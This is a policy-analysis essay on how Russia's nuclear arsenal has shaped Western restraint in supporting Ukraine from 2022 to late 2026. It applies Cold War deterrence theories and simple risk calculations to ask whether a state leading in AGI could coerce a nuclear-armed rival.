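# Russian nuclear threats and Western support for Ukraine: what the case shows about the limits of superior power, and what it implies for a state that leads in AGI

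## The war, the two sides' resources and the question

Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, eight years after it seized Crimea and part of the Donbas, the industrial region in Ukraine's east. The war is the largest in Europe since 1945. The members of NATO, the military alliance that joins the United States and Canada to most of Europe, gave Ukraine money, weapons, training and intelligence. But they sent no forces to fight, held some weapons back for months or years, and restricted where Ukraine could fire others. Meanwhile, Russian leaders kept reminding them of Russia's nuclear arsenal.

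Analysts disagree about how much of the West's restraint is due to Russia's nuclear arsenal. The answer bears on the wider question of what a state far ahead in wealth and technology can make a nuclear-armed rival do. People who study artificial intelligence have recently taken up this question because some of them expect AI to give one state a lead of that size.

### The war from 2022 to December 2026

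Russia planned to seize Kyiv within days and all of Ukraine within weeks or months (Chyba 2025, *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review*). Ukrainian resistance, supported by Western intelligence and arms, defeated that plan, and by April 2022 Russian troops had left the north of the country. In September a Ukrainian counter-attack drove them out of most of the Kharkiv region. President Vladimir Putin responded that month by calling up reservists, declaring four Ukrainian regions part of Russia and citing the American atomic bombings of 1945 as a "precedent". Western governments probably took the nuclear danger most seriously in the weeks that followed. In November Russian troops withdrew from the city of Kherson.

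After that the front moved little. A Ukrainian counteroffensive in the summer of 2023 gained little ground, and Russia then advanced slowly through 2024 and 2025. By mid-2025 Russian casualties may have reached a million, including as many as 250,000 dead. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of NATO throughout the Cold War, both joined, and Finland's entry added 830 miles to the alliance's border with Russia.

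Western countries sent heavier weapons over the same period. The United States agreed in the summer of 2023 to let European allies give Ukraine American-made F-16 fighters, and in early 2024 it began sending significant numbers of ATACMS, missiles with a range of nearly 200 miles. It lifted its ban on firing them into Russia only later, as Masters notes in *Here's How Much Aid the United States Has Sent Ukraine*. But since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, Congress has enacted no significant new aid, and his administration paused deliveries twice that year. It does let NATO allies buy American weapons for Ukraine through the Prioritized Ukraine Requirements List (PURL).

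Russia's advance stalled in 2026, and it shifted its main effort to air attacks. The Straits Times reported in *Ukraine allies see war going into 2027* (2026) that by September European and American officials had resigned themselves to a war lasting into 2027 and expected Russia to spend the winter attacking Ukraine's power and heating systems. By mid-October Ukraine had almost run out of interceptor missiles, according to Masters, and as of 21 October Washington had not approved the transfer of more.

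Russia has been doing poorly on the ground. The military analyst Ivan Torres, who publishes as Jomini of the West (2026), judged in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* that the Russian autumn offensive in the Donbas had very likely run out of strength. In the last week of November Russia suffered its sixth net loss of territory in a row, though the smallest of the six. This is one analyst's measurement, and he reports moderate confidence in it, but it fits what American intelligence chiefs say in public. In early December CIA director John Ratcliffe described the war as "virtually a strategic stalemate", as Culverwell (2026) reports in *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*. Ukraine has stepped up long-range attacks on Russia, including on Moscow and St Petersburg.

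Diplomacy has produced no deal yet. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has offered a ceasefire along the present front line. Russia also wants Ukraine to give up the parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions that Russian troops have failed to capture, and the Kremlin has rejected every attempt to start talks on other terms, most recently in Abu Dhabi in November. That month *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (The New Voice of Ukraine) relayed a New York Times report that Putin intended to fight on at least until the end of winter. European, Ukrainian and American officials met at the start of December to settle a common position, and the European Commission afterwards called them "fully aligned" (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). Ratcliffe guesses that Putin will consider a deal only if this winter fails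 to break Ukraine.

### Economies, defence budgets and aid

Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. Including the other NATO members nearly doubles that ratio. At market exchange rates, the alliance produced roughly $55 trillion of goods and services in 2024, and Russia a little over $2 trillion. NATO members spent about $1.5 trillion on defence that year, some ten times Russia's roughly $150 billion.

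These ratios overstate the imbalance somewhat. A rouble buys more soldiers and shells inside Russia than the exchange rate implies, and after adjusting for local prices, the American economy is only about four times the size of Russia's. Russia also spends a far larger share of its economy on its military, around 7 percent, compared with a NATO average of 2.6 percent according to Chyba. Even so, he assumes Russia knows it would lose a conventional war with NATO.

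Only a small part of this wealth has reached Ukraine. The usual source for comparing donors is the Kiel Institute, a German economic research institute that separates aid governments have only promised from aid they have delivered or earmarked for delivery. Totals vary widely depending on what is counted. Congress has made $196 billion available for spending related to the war, but only about $127 billion of that directly supports Ukraine. Much of the rest pays for other needs, such as the American military presence in Europe. The German government reports €100 billion in bilateral aid, but the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* counts only €41.7 billion. It excludes €35.9 billion spent inside Germany, largely on refugees, and €22.0 billion in future military commitments. *The question of long-term EU support to Ukraine*, from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM),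 gives a figure for the European Union as a whole, and the UK government's factsheet *UK Support to Ukraine* (2026) covers British aid.

| Donor | Aid since February 2022 | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU institutions and member states | €195 billion | Financial, military and humanitarian aid | PISM |
| United States | about $127 billion (€115 billion) | Aid that directly supports Ukraine | Masters; PISM |
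| Germany | €41.7 billion | Bilateral aid; overlaps with the EU total | Kiel Institute |
| United Kingdom | up to £25 billion | £16 billion of it military; also includes export-finance cover | UK government |

The donors count their aid differently, so the rows do not add up to a grand total. As a rough guide, the EU and American figures together come to about €310 billion over roughly four years, or near 0.2 percent of what the NATO economies produced in that time.

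The balance between donors has also shifted from the United States to Europe. American military aid averaged €17.3 billion a year from 2022 to 2024 and fell to €0.4 billion in 2025, according to *Germany triples, Britain doubles* (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Trebesch and Nishikawa found in *Europe steps up* (2026) that Europe almost made up the loss by raising its military aid 67 percent above the average of the three previous years and its financial and humanitarian aid 59 percent. In 2026 the EU began paying out a €90 billion loan meant to cover Ukraine's budget and defence needs for two years.

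However, a donor can be rich, willing to help and unafraid of Russia and still have no weapons to send, because money cannot always buy them. In the first half of 2026, European donors bought at least €3 billion of military aid from American companies, about 30 percent of everything they ordered from industry, according to the Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker* update of August 2026. More than 90 percent of the aid delivered through PURL came from American stockpiles. Europe has few alternatives to Patriot, the air-defence system Ukraine most wants.

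### The nuclear balance

The two sides have nuclear arsenals of roughly equal size. The Federation of American Scientists, which compiles the standard public estimates, estimated that there were 12,331 warheads worldwide in 2025. Russia had about 5,450, the United States about 5,280, France 290 and Britain 225. New START, the last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

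Russia has a clear lead in tactical nuclear weapons, the shorter-range kind built for use on or near a battlefield. Chyba cites estimates that Russia has more than a thousand. NATO's lower-yield options are perhaps 200 gravity bombs, hundreds of air-launched cruise missiles and a few submarine warheads.

The number of warheads a state has matters less than whether it has a *secure second strike*, the ability to retaliate with devastating nuclear force after absorbing a first strike. A state gets this by making its forces hard to find and hard to destroy all at once. Russia keeps some of its missiles on submarines and others on large trucks that move around the country. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine could still face devastating retaliation. An economy 15 times larger than Russia's does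 not, in itself, remove Russia's ability to retaliate.

### Deterrence, compellence and the nuclear shadow

*Deterrence* means dissuading an opponent from acting, either by convincing it that the action will fail (denial) or by threatening punishment. Threatening punishment is harder for the deterring side. According to Chyba, the opponent must hear the threat, believe it, find it severe enough, and trust that it won't be punished anyway if it holds back.

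*Compellence* means making an opponent stop or undo what it is already doing. Strategists usually think it is harder than deterrence, because the opponent has to back down visibly. Both sides in this war have tried deterrence and compellence. NATO tried to deter the invasion and failed, and since then it has wanted Russia to halt and withdraw. Russia has tried to deter NATO from joining the fighting and from sending certain weapons, and to compel Ukraine to give up land.

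The *nuclear shadow* is the influence that possible nuclear use has on decisions, whether or not anyone makes an explicit threat. An American official who rules out sending pilots to Ukraine because it might end in nuclear war is responding to this shadow, even if Russia has made no threats for months. A count of Russian threats will therefore miss part of the effect, and may include many threats that influenced no one.

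*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as skilled people. There is no agreed test for it. An *AGI leader* would be a state whose AGI gives it a large economic, technological and military lead over its rivals.

### Bounded superiority as a hypothesis

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argue that nuclear deterrence would limit even a state that leads in AGI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy said there is a limit to how far a stronger state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival. It can press the rival on many issues, but pressure on the rival's territory or its regime's survival risks nuclear escalation, and at that point willingness to take risks matters more than wealth. His example was the United States and Russia.

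The general hypothesis, which can be called *bounded superiority*, is that a state far ahead in wealth, technology and conventional force still cannot impose its will on a nuclear-armed rival over what that rival considers vital. The war in Ukraine could count against this hypothesis in two ways. NATO governments may have held back for reasons that had little to do with Russian nuclear weapons. Or they may have feared those weapons more than they should have, and a bolder coalition could have achieved much more at no great risk. Evidence that leaders were afraid would answer the first doubt, but it would not show that their fear was justified.

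If the hypothesis is right, donors should have been most careful when nuclear use looked most likely, and about the steps most likely to provoke it, such as allowing strikes deep inside Russia or sending their own troops. The leaders who made the decisions should also have cited nuclear risk as their reason, preferably in private records as well as in speeches, since fear of escalation is a respectable public excuse for not wanting to pay.

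Restraint that follows weapons stocks, cost or domestic politics would count against the hypothesis. The collapse of American aid in 2025 looks like such a case, because it followed a change of president, not a sudden rise in nuclear danger. The shortage of interceptors in October 2026 is another, because a missile that shoots down other missiles over Ukraine is about the least provocative weapon a donor can send. Threats that NATO ignored without consequence would also count against it. Chyba describes Washington as testing Russia's possible red lines step by step, sending a somewhat heavier weapon or loosening a restriction, and going further if Moscow answered only with words. This record is mixed evidence, because a government with no fear of escalation would hardly have moved in steps, yet the steps did end with American missiles landing in Russia.

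It is also hard to separate fear of nuclear weapons from fear of a major war, because a major war could turn nuclear. Chyba makes this point about Russia's caution, and it applies equally to NATO's. The ideal comparison would be a Russia with the same army and no nuclear warheads. NATO would expect to beat that Russia, which suggests the warheads added to NATO's caution, but governments have many reasons to avoid a large war they expect to win.

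The case also tests only one form of the hypothesis, because NATO supported a third state and did not fight Russia itself. No treaty required NATO to do more. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, but the text specified no consequences for a breach beyond an appeal to the UN Security Council, where all three hold a veto. Most NATO governments plainly cared less about Ukraine's territory than about their own, so they might have shown some of the same caution towards a rival without nuclear weapons. Russia has also held back from openly attacking NATO members, which are bound to defend one another under Article 5 of the alliance's treaty. It has harassed them and entered their airspace, but it has not openly attacked the supply lines that run through them to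 Ukraine.

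## What deterrence theory predicts when the stronger side faces a nuclear power

Russia could not credibly threaten to destroy Washington over a shipment of tanks to Ukraine, because the United States would destroy Moscow in reply. American strategists faced the same problem during the Cold War, when they tried to work out how a state could gain anything from a weapon that would be suicidal to use. Their answers still frame most analysis of the war in Ukraine, but they conflict with one another and lead to different expectations about what NATO would dare to do.

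### The threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the most influential answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He starts from ordinary threats, which usually work only if the threatener seems certain to act. Someone who says he *may* act admits that he still has a choice. His opponent will guess that he won't act, because acting would hurt him too, and if he then does nothing, he confirms the guess.

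Schelling's solution is to leave the last step to war partly outside anyone's control. In a crisis, forces go on alert and commanders expect an attack, so a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misread manoeuvre is more likely to start a war that neither government wanted. Because both governments know this, a state can press its opponent by provoking a crisis or enlarging a small war. Doing so exposes both sides to some chance of catastrophe, which the opponent can lower by giving way. The threat is believable because it can come true without either government choosing a suicidal war. Schelling called it "the threat that leaves something to chance", and using it deliberately is called *brinkmanship*.

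The risk of war has to be real, so the state making the threat runs it too. In Schelling's example, nobody believes a man in a rowing boat who says he will tip it over and drown everyone, but he becomes more convincing once he starts rocking it. The risk also has to be small. A state that threatens certain war and fails to deter must fight or back down, while a state that threatens a one-in-twenty chance of war can carry out its threat and still have a 95% chance of avoiding war.

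Small risks add up, though, if the opponent holds out. A 1 percent risk every week comes to about 41 percent over a year. Even a 0.1 percent risk every week from the invasion to December 2026 would come to about 22 percent.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to limited wars. Introducing a new weapon or expanding the battlefield has a direct military effect, but it also makes everyone a little less sure that they can control the war. He pictured a series of trip wires, each of which might or might not set off an explosion, with the odds rising as the enemy moves from one wire to the next. In Ukraine, this predicts that NATO governments would hesitate somewhat over sending tanks, more over missiles that can reach Russia, and most over sending their own troops. It also predicts that they would hesitate over a weapon because it is new to the war, as well as because of its firepower.

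It also matters who has to make the next move. If one driver parks across a road, the other must decide whether to crash into him. Making the parked driver move is harder, because the other driver has to set a collision in motion that only the parked driver can prevent. Russia is like the parked driver when it tells NATO to stay out of the war. When it tells NATO to stop sending arms that are already on their way, it is like the other driver, and has to start something painful or frightening and keep it going until NATO gives in.

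*RJISSF's Policy Roundtable II-5*, from an academic forum on international security, notes that Schelling's strategy assumes a strong possibility of inadvertent war. If leaders keep firm control of their weapons, they have little risk to manipulate. Pauly and McDermott (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, find another source of risk in the leaders themselves, who differ in their tolerance for risk, emotional self-control and resilience. Neither side can be sure what the other's leader is feeling. On this account, a threat can be credible even if the command system never malfunctions, because a frightened or humiliated president might do something he would not do when calm.

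### Wrestling match or auction

If both sides can raise the risk of nuclear war, military strength alone no longer settles a dispute. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), compares an intense conflict between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match. Size, strength and skill decide it, and the stronger side may win even if it cares less about the prize. When both sides have nuclear weapons, he compares the conflict to an auction. The states bid by running nuclear risk, or even by accepting limited nuclear damage, and a state that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid.

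Fearon's example is North Korea, which has about 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a state would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now North Korea's arsenal makes an invasion very dangerous, and the country has kept its nuclear programme despite America's enormous advantage in warheads and conventional forces. Fearon concludes that nuclear weapons make the balance of interests at least as important as the balance of conventional power, and he expects this to remain true with AGI.

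Both sides in this auction run whatever risk the bidding has created, including the side that finally gives way, whereas in an ordinary auction only the winner pays. A state with good reason to expect defeat should therefore drop out early. Long contests happen when each side thinks it cares more, or when neither knows how much the other cares.

The auction model predicts different results in different places. Russia probably cares more about Ukraine than the United States does, so it should be able to keep American forces out. The United States and its allies care more about Poland than Russia does, so Russia should avoid attacking the depots and railways there, even though they supply Ukraine. Russia may also care more about some parts of Ukraine than others, in which case NATO should have been more nervous about helping Ukraine attack Crimea than about helping it recover Kherson. Ukraine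 cares about its own territory more than any other country does, but it has no nuclear weapons to bid with.

But this argument can easily become circular. If NATO holds back, an analyst can say that Russia cared more, and if NATO goes ahead, that Russia cared less than it claimed. Testing the argument requires evidence of how much each side cares that doesn't depend on who gave way. It is also unclear whose interests count, because a defeat that Russia would survive might still bring down Putin.

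### The stability–instability paradox

In 1965 the American strategist Glenn Snyder argued that nuclear deterrence can make conventional war more likely. Maeda's *Modern Warfare and the Nuclear Shadow* summarises his reasoning. If both sides have a secure second strike, starting an all-out nuclear war would be suicidal, so neither would do it in response to a modest conventional attack. Each side knows this about the other, which makes such an attack safer, and Snyder wrote that both sides "will be less inhibited about initiating conventional war". This is called the *stability–instability paradox*, because stability at the nuclear level encourages instability at lower levels of violence.

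The political scientist Robert Jervis developed the idea and explained its limits. Nuclear deterrence is never stable enough to make a conventional war between nuclear powers completely safe, because any such war might escalate. Schelling's argument depends on a real danger that small wars will grow, whereas Snyder's depends on leaders thinking that danger is low.

Robert Powell's mathematical model offers a way to combine the two. As Maeda explains, Powell let the risk of nuclear escalation depend on how much conventional force a state uses. If that risk climbs steeply, states avoid large wars but become more willing to fight small ones. The war in Ukraine is large, but NATO's part in it is at the low end of the scale because NATO has no troops in combat.

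Kydd's *Will NATO Fight Russia over Ukraine?*, written a month after the invasion, applies the paradox to three levels of conflict: proxy wars and terrorism, direct conventional war, and nuclear war. It argues that NATO would probably win a direct conventional war, but that a losing Russia might then use nuclear weapons, so NATO cannot safely exploit its strength. Russia's nuclear arsenal therefore frees it to invade a neighbour outside the alliance.

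The same steps also protect NATO's aid, because Russia does not want a direct war either. It would expect to lose the conventional part, and nobody would win the nuclear part. As long as NATO stays at the lowest level, sending shells but not pilots, Russia has little reason to escalate against it. Kydd points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where each superpower armed people who were fighting the other's troops and neither made much use of nuclear threats.

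The shield interpretation caught on first. David Cooper argued in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Has the Forgotten “Stability-Instability Paradox” Belatedly Reared Its Ugly Head in Ukraine?* (2023) that Russia's nuclear gambit seemed to have worked, because Western countries had ruled out intervention in advance and were refusing to send combat aircraft and longer-range missiles. Park, in *Nuclear Opportunism*, responds to the objection that the stability-instability paradox covers only wars between two nuclear states. He extends it to cases like Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, by arguing that a nuclear balance between Russia and Ukraine's backers is enough.

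Kydd's account predicts that NATO will supply arms fairly freely but stop short of direct combat. He placed a no-fly zone beyond that limit, because NATO would have to confront Russian forces to enforce it. In a poll he cites, 40 percent of international relations scholars expected such a zone to draw the two sides into a large conventional war, and 13 percent thought it could lead to nuclear use. Schelling's account instead predicts that caution will grow gradually, with hesitation over each new type of weapon. If governments agonised over missiles for months, as Cooper observed, then Kydd's account explains the absence of NATO troops better than it explains the delays.

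There is also some doubt about whether the paradox exists. E-International Relations' *Ignore the Paradox* cites a statistical study by Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller, which found that between 1945 and 2000 pairs of nuclear states were neither more nor less likely than other pairs to fight wars or have low-level conflicts. *Ignore the Paradox* also compares cases from 1954 to 2010 and finds that only the Kargil War of 1999 between India and Pakistan fits the theory, though experts disagree about whether it does. Kargil also counts against Kydd's view that nuclear parity should prevent direct fighting, because Indian and Pakistani forces fought each other. The article adds that no version of the theory gives a clear boundary between low-level and medium-level conflict.

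Maeda has a partial reply. The paradox is about the difference between a stable nuclear balance and an unstable one, so comparing nuclear states with other states does not quite test it. He also treats stable deterrence as making aggression easier, and looks elsewhere for the motive. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute and less able to explain the invasion of February 2022. Russia may have invaded mainly because it wanted Ukraine and expected it to collapse.

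### Rules about direct clashes and limited wars

Cold War practice provides a boundary that the paradox does not. Alexander George, who studied how the superpowers managed crises, identified a "basic rule of prudence": neither superpower starts military action against the other's forces, not even a minor clash between uniformed personnel. A corollary is that neither lets a regional ally drag it into a war with the other. *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Allison, 2025) uses George's and Schelling's work to explain Western and Russian behaviour since 2022.

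These were habits that no treaty required. The superpowers learned them from experience, especially the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when they came close to breaking them. George's rule predicts that NATO will not attack Russian troops in Ukraine and that Russia will not attack NATO troops in Poland. The corollary predicts friction between Ukraine and its donors, because Ukraine would gain if NATO joined the fighting and the donors are determined to stay out of it.

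Below this level, George described ad hoc ground rules that keep a limited war from expanding. States can limit four things:

- weapons, by number or by type
- targets, by number or by kind
- participants, including which personnel take part and what they do
- geography, meaning where the fighting takes place

A donor can adjust these limits separately. It can provide a missile but forbid its use against targets in Russia, or train Ukrainian soldiers in Germany but keep instructors out of Ukraine. So if George is right, some Western limits should give way while others hold. Since nobody writes such rules down, each side has to infer them from what the other says and tolerates. Allison notes that this became harder after the invasion, when the two sides cut back their diplomatic contacts and had to rely more on public statements.

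Unwritten rules are also easy to erode. A government that promises a drastic response to a major challenge will rarely carry it out over a trivial one. Schelling saw that an intruder can start with an intrusion too small to provoke a reaction and then increase it "by imperceptible degrees". This is usually called *salami-slicing*, a name that *Salami Tactics (2021)* traces to Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian communist leader, who claimed in the late 1940s to have disposed of his rivals like slices of salami.

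Strategists usually discuss salami tactics as something an aggressor does, but Allison applies the idea to the donors, who improved the weapons they sent in increments so that no single delivery looked like a dramatic challenge. Russia can use the same tactic against NATO through sabotage or brief flights into allied airspace. The defender's best counter is to keep the boundary vague, so that the other side never knows which step will be too large. But an opponent can also read a vague warning as a bluff.

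### Good at deterring, bad at compelling?

Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann are more sceptical about what nuclear threats can achieve. In *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), they argue that nuclear weapons are much better for self-defence than for taking things from other states. They studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state made a demand of another and backed it with a military threat. Nuclear-armed states were no more likely to get their way than others.

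Their explanation is that a nuclear attack is a believable response to an invasion but not to a refusal to hand over a province. Attacking over a province would do the attacker enormous political and military harm, and might ruin the province. If they are right, Russia should have succeeded in keeping NATO's forces out of Ukraine but failed to make Ukraine surrender land or to make NATO cut off aid.

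Maeda reaches a similar conclusion about the first three years of the war. He argues that a nuclear strike to stop supply deliveries would have been far out of proportion to the goal, and that it is doubtful any target in Ukraine requires one. A strike would also have undercut Russia's claim that Russians and Ukrainians are one people. He thinks the threats did help deter direct intervention, but acknowledges that this conclusion is provisional until Western governments release their internal records.

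Weapons that donors had not yet sent are a harder case. Russia is trying to deter a new act when it warns against sending a new type of missile, but it is trying to compel when it demands an end to deliveries of that missile. On the sceptical view, Russian threats could therefore delay each new type of weapon but not reverse a decision once deliveries had begun. If a donor withdrew a weapon from Ukraine after a Russian nuclear warning, that would be strong evidence against this view.

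Jervis argued in *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* (1979) that once each side can destroy the other, extra warheads add little and the outcome depends on resolve. Matthew Kroenig replied in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that a state with the superior arsenal can expect to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run more risk. He examined 52 pairings of opponents in crises between nuclear powers and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to achieve its aims. But those pairings come from a small number of crises, and states with nuclear superiority often have other kinds of strength too, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from the warheads.

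Under Kroenig's theory, neither Russia nor the United States should have had much of an advantage in the war in Ukraine, because their nuclear arsenals are about the same size. If tactical weapons count separately, Russia should have had some advantage. Maeda thinks tactical weapons matter, because a threat to use one small weapon near the front is easier to believe than a threat to start an all-out exchange. Kroenig's theory also implies that Britain, with its much smaller arsenal, should have been more cautious than the United States, unless it could rely on the American arsenal as if it were its own.

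### How much added risk a step can justify

A simple calculation shows why these disagreements are hard to settle inside a government. Suppose that a step, such as sending a new missile, is worth V to the donor. Nuclear use would cost the donor D, and the step raises the probability of nuclear use by Δp. The donor should take the step only if

V > Δp × D, or equivalently Δp < V/D.

If nuclear use would be a thousand times as bad as the step is good, D = 1,000V and the limit on added risk is one in a thousand, or 0.1 percentage points. A missile that raised the risk from 1 percent to 1.05 percent would be within the limit, but one that raised it to 1.2 percent would exceed it.

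No intelligence service can measure the risk of nuclear war that finely. Two advisers could agree about how much Ukraine matters and how terrible nuclear war would be, and still give opposite advice because one thinks the missile adds 0.05 points to the risk and the other thinks 0.2. The calculation should also include the risk of holding back. If a Russian victory would make a later war with NATO more likely, refusing the missile also carries a nuclear risk, and the net Δp from sending it could be negative.

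An economy many times larger than Russia's lets NATO buy more missiles, but it does not raise the risk that NATO should accept for each one, because the donor's wealth does not appear in the formula. If anything, a richer country has more to lose. The acceptable risk depends on how much the donor values the step, which is Fearon's point about the balance of interests. If Ukraine valued the missile fifty times as highly as the donor did and considered nuclear use just as bad, it would accept an added risk of 5 percentage points. Donor and recipient could then disagree in good faith about the step even if they had identical intelligence.

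Kroenig's argument is about D, the damage from a Russian attack. If American nuclear superiority were great enough to halve that damage, the limit on acceptable risk would rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. Even if he is right that superiority helps, the United States could accept only a very small risk over a stake of this size.

The formula also shows when salami-slicing, or splitting a large step into small ones, makes sense. A donor gains nothing by splitting one step into ten if each has a tenth of the value and a tenth of the risk. Splitting helps if the ten small steps together provoke Russia less than the large one would, or if the donor can learn from Russia's reaction and stop in time. But moving slowly also gives Russia time to adapt.

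Real leaders may be more cautious than such a calculation suggests. Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, amends Schelling because he thinks leaders who talk about nuclear weapons are manipulating the fear of nuclear war more than a calculated risk of it. He thinks people dread even getting close to a situation that could slide into nuclear war.

### What unanswered crossings reveal

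Can a donor learn that a threat is empty by defying it? Suppose NATO governments initially see a 20 percent chance that Russia's nuclear threat is real rather than a bluff. Suppose also that each time they cross its red line, Russia would carry out a real threat half the time and a bluff never.

NATO crosses the line once and nothing happens. There was a 10 percent chance of a real threat that Russia happened not to carry out, and an 80 percent chance of a bluff. The probability that the threat is real is now 10/90, or about 11 percent. After four crossings without a response it is

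(0.2 × 0.5⁴) / (0.2 × 0.5⁴ + 0.8) ≈ 1.5 percent.

A government that held these beliefs would have been reckless to begin, even though this looks like a good argument for boldness. The first crossing alone had a 10 percent chance of bringing a nuclear response, a hundred times the limit in the previous example, and all four together had a chance of almost 19 percent. Even the fifth would carry a risk of about 0.8 percent, nearly eight times that limit.

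The larger problem is the assumption that Russia's nuclear threat, if real, covers the steps NATO has already taken. Suppose Russia would use nuclear weapons to prevent the loss of Crimea, or to stop NATO troops from entering the war, but never over a shipment of tanks. It would then do nothing about the tanks whether or not its threat was real, so NATO would learn nothing from its inaction. The probability that the threat was real would stay at 20 percent no matter how many lines of this kind NATO crossed.

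The table shows how far the belief falls under different assumptions. In the middle case, the initial 20 percent is split equally between a line at the present steps and a line further on. In the last case, Russia's line is where NATO thinks it is, but if the threat is real, each crossing carries only a 1 percent chance of nuclear use.

| Unanswered crossings | Line here, 50% chance each time | Line here or further on | Line only further on | Line here, 1% chance each time |
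|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11.1% | 15.8% | 20% | 19.8% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 13.5% | 20% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 12.3% | 20% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 11.7% | 20% | 19.4% |

In the middle case, the probability never drops below about 11 percent, however many times NATO crosses the nearer line. Almost all of the remaining probability comes from the further line, which bolder steps would approach. The last column reflects Schelling's warning that if a state provokes a crisis and no war follows, it has little reason to think its original estimate of the danger was wrong, just as someone who survives one round of Russian roulette shouldn't conclude that the game is safe.

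Perkovich worries that people who treat every menacing remark as a threat may stop listening before a real one comes, and that people who dismiss them all as bluff may miss the moment when an opponent becomes desperate. The arithmetic suggests, roughly, that past defiance is a useful guide to similar steps but not to much more provocative ones. Four deliveries of tanks without a nuclear response are decent evidence about a fifth, but very poor evidence about sending crews to operate the tanks.

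## What Russia threatened, and when

To judge whether Russia means a nuclear threat, a government first has to work out what Russia has threatened to do and what would trigger it. This is difficult because Russian officials have talked about nuclear weapons hundreds of times since 2022 but have seldom said "if you do this, we will use them". More often they have warned that the war could get out of hand or quoted Russia's published doctrine, and sometimes they have denied threatening anyone.

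### Two collections of nuclear signals

Two research teams have collected these remarks, along with the missile tests, exercises and deployments that accompanied them. One team, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, published *Deter and Divide* (Williams, Hartigan and colleagues, 2023). It covers Russian nuclear statements and activities from the first 18 months of the invasion, together with the responses of NATO and Western governments. In a later brief, *The Long Shadow*, the same team put the total at nearly 450 public statements, policy announcements and military developments. That total includes Western responses, so it is not a count of Russian threats. The team divided the 18 months into three phases and found that Russian signalling was most intense in October 2022. Neither text gives coding rules or a scale of intensity,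 so that finding rests on the team's judgment.

The other collection began at the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a foreign-policy institute in Berlin. *Nuclear rhetoric and escalation management in Russia's war against Ukraine* (Horovitz and Arndt, 2023) covered roughly the first year of the war. Liviu Horovitz has since extended the work with Michal Smetana of Charles University in Prague. *Documentation Nuclear Escalation Dynamics* (Horovitz and Smetana) describes the current version, which runs from autumn 2021 to January 2025 and contains more than 400 statements and actions by both sides. It sorts Russian signals into eight categories and Western signals into another eight, and the definitions are published.

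| Russian category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restated deterrence | Repeating existing doctrine or red lines | Kremlin spokesman quotes the doctrine, March 2022 |
| New conditions | "If–then" threats that go beyond the doctrine | Putin's warning to outsiders, 24 February 2022 |
| Actions | Exercises, missile tests, first use of a new nuclear-capable missile | First Oreshnik strike, November 2024 |
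| Hints of change | Suggesting that policy or deployments may change | Talk of resuming nuclear tests, 2024 |
| Formal changes | New doctrine, treaty suspensions, deployments abroad | Suspension of New START, February 2023 |
| Escalation risk | Warning that events could run out of control | Warning of a "direct armed clash", September 2022 |
| Blame deflection | Presenting a Russian step as a fair answer to the West | Putin compares Belarus with NATO practice, March 2023 |
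| De-escalation | Lowering the temperature | Statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, November 2022 |

Horovitz and Smetana supply the examples of new conditions, actions and formal changes. The others are remarks in CSIS publications that fit their definitions.

Most of the Russian signals are warnings of escalation risk, according to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *New working paper* (2025). Western governments mostly tried to deter Russia from using nuclear weapons, defend the norm against their use and reduce tensions, and they largely avoided explicit nuclear threats. Horovitz and Smetana define escalation-risk warnings using Schelling's idea of a threat that leaves something to chance. Such a warning helps Russia because it names no line that NATO could cross to expose a bluff, but it also gives donors little idea of which steps would be safe.

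The totals mean little. CSIS's collection averages about 25 entries a month and SWP's about 10, even though SWP's also covers the autumn of 2022. Perkovich, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), mentions a third count of 135 nuclear threats by the American broadcaster Voice of America. Much of the difference must come from what each team chose to include. In the SWP chronology, an exercise and the accompanying speech can produce two entries, and a remark by a former president is listed in the same column as an order from Putin.

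### The first eighteen months

Putin made the first threat on 24 February 2022, as Russian troops invaded Ukraine. He told anyone tempted to interfere that Russia would respond immediately, with consequences "such as you have never seen in your entire history". He did not name nuclear weapons, but Russia had just held a large nuclear exercise.

Three days later he ordered Russia's deterrence forces onto "high combat alert", citing sanctions and "aggressive statements" by NATO officials. The next day his defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, reported extra staff at the command posts of the strategic nuclear forces. American officials said they did not fully understand the order and had seen no "muscle movements" in the forces. Williams and colleagues note that some experts guessed Russia had put its command network on higher readiness, but nobody confirmed it.

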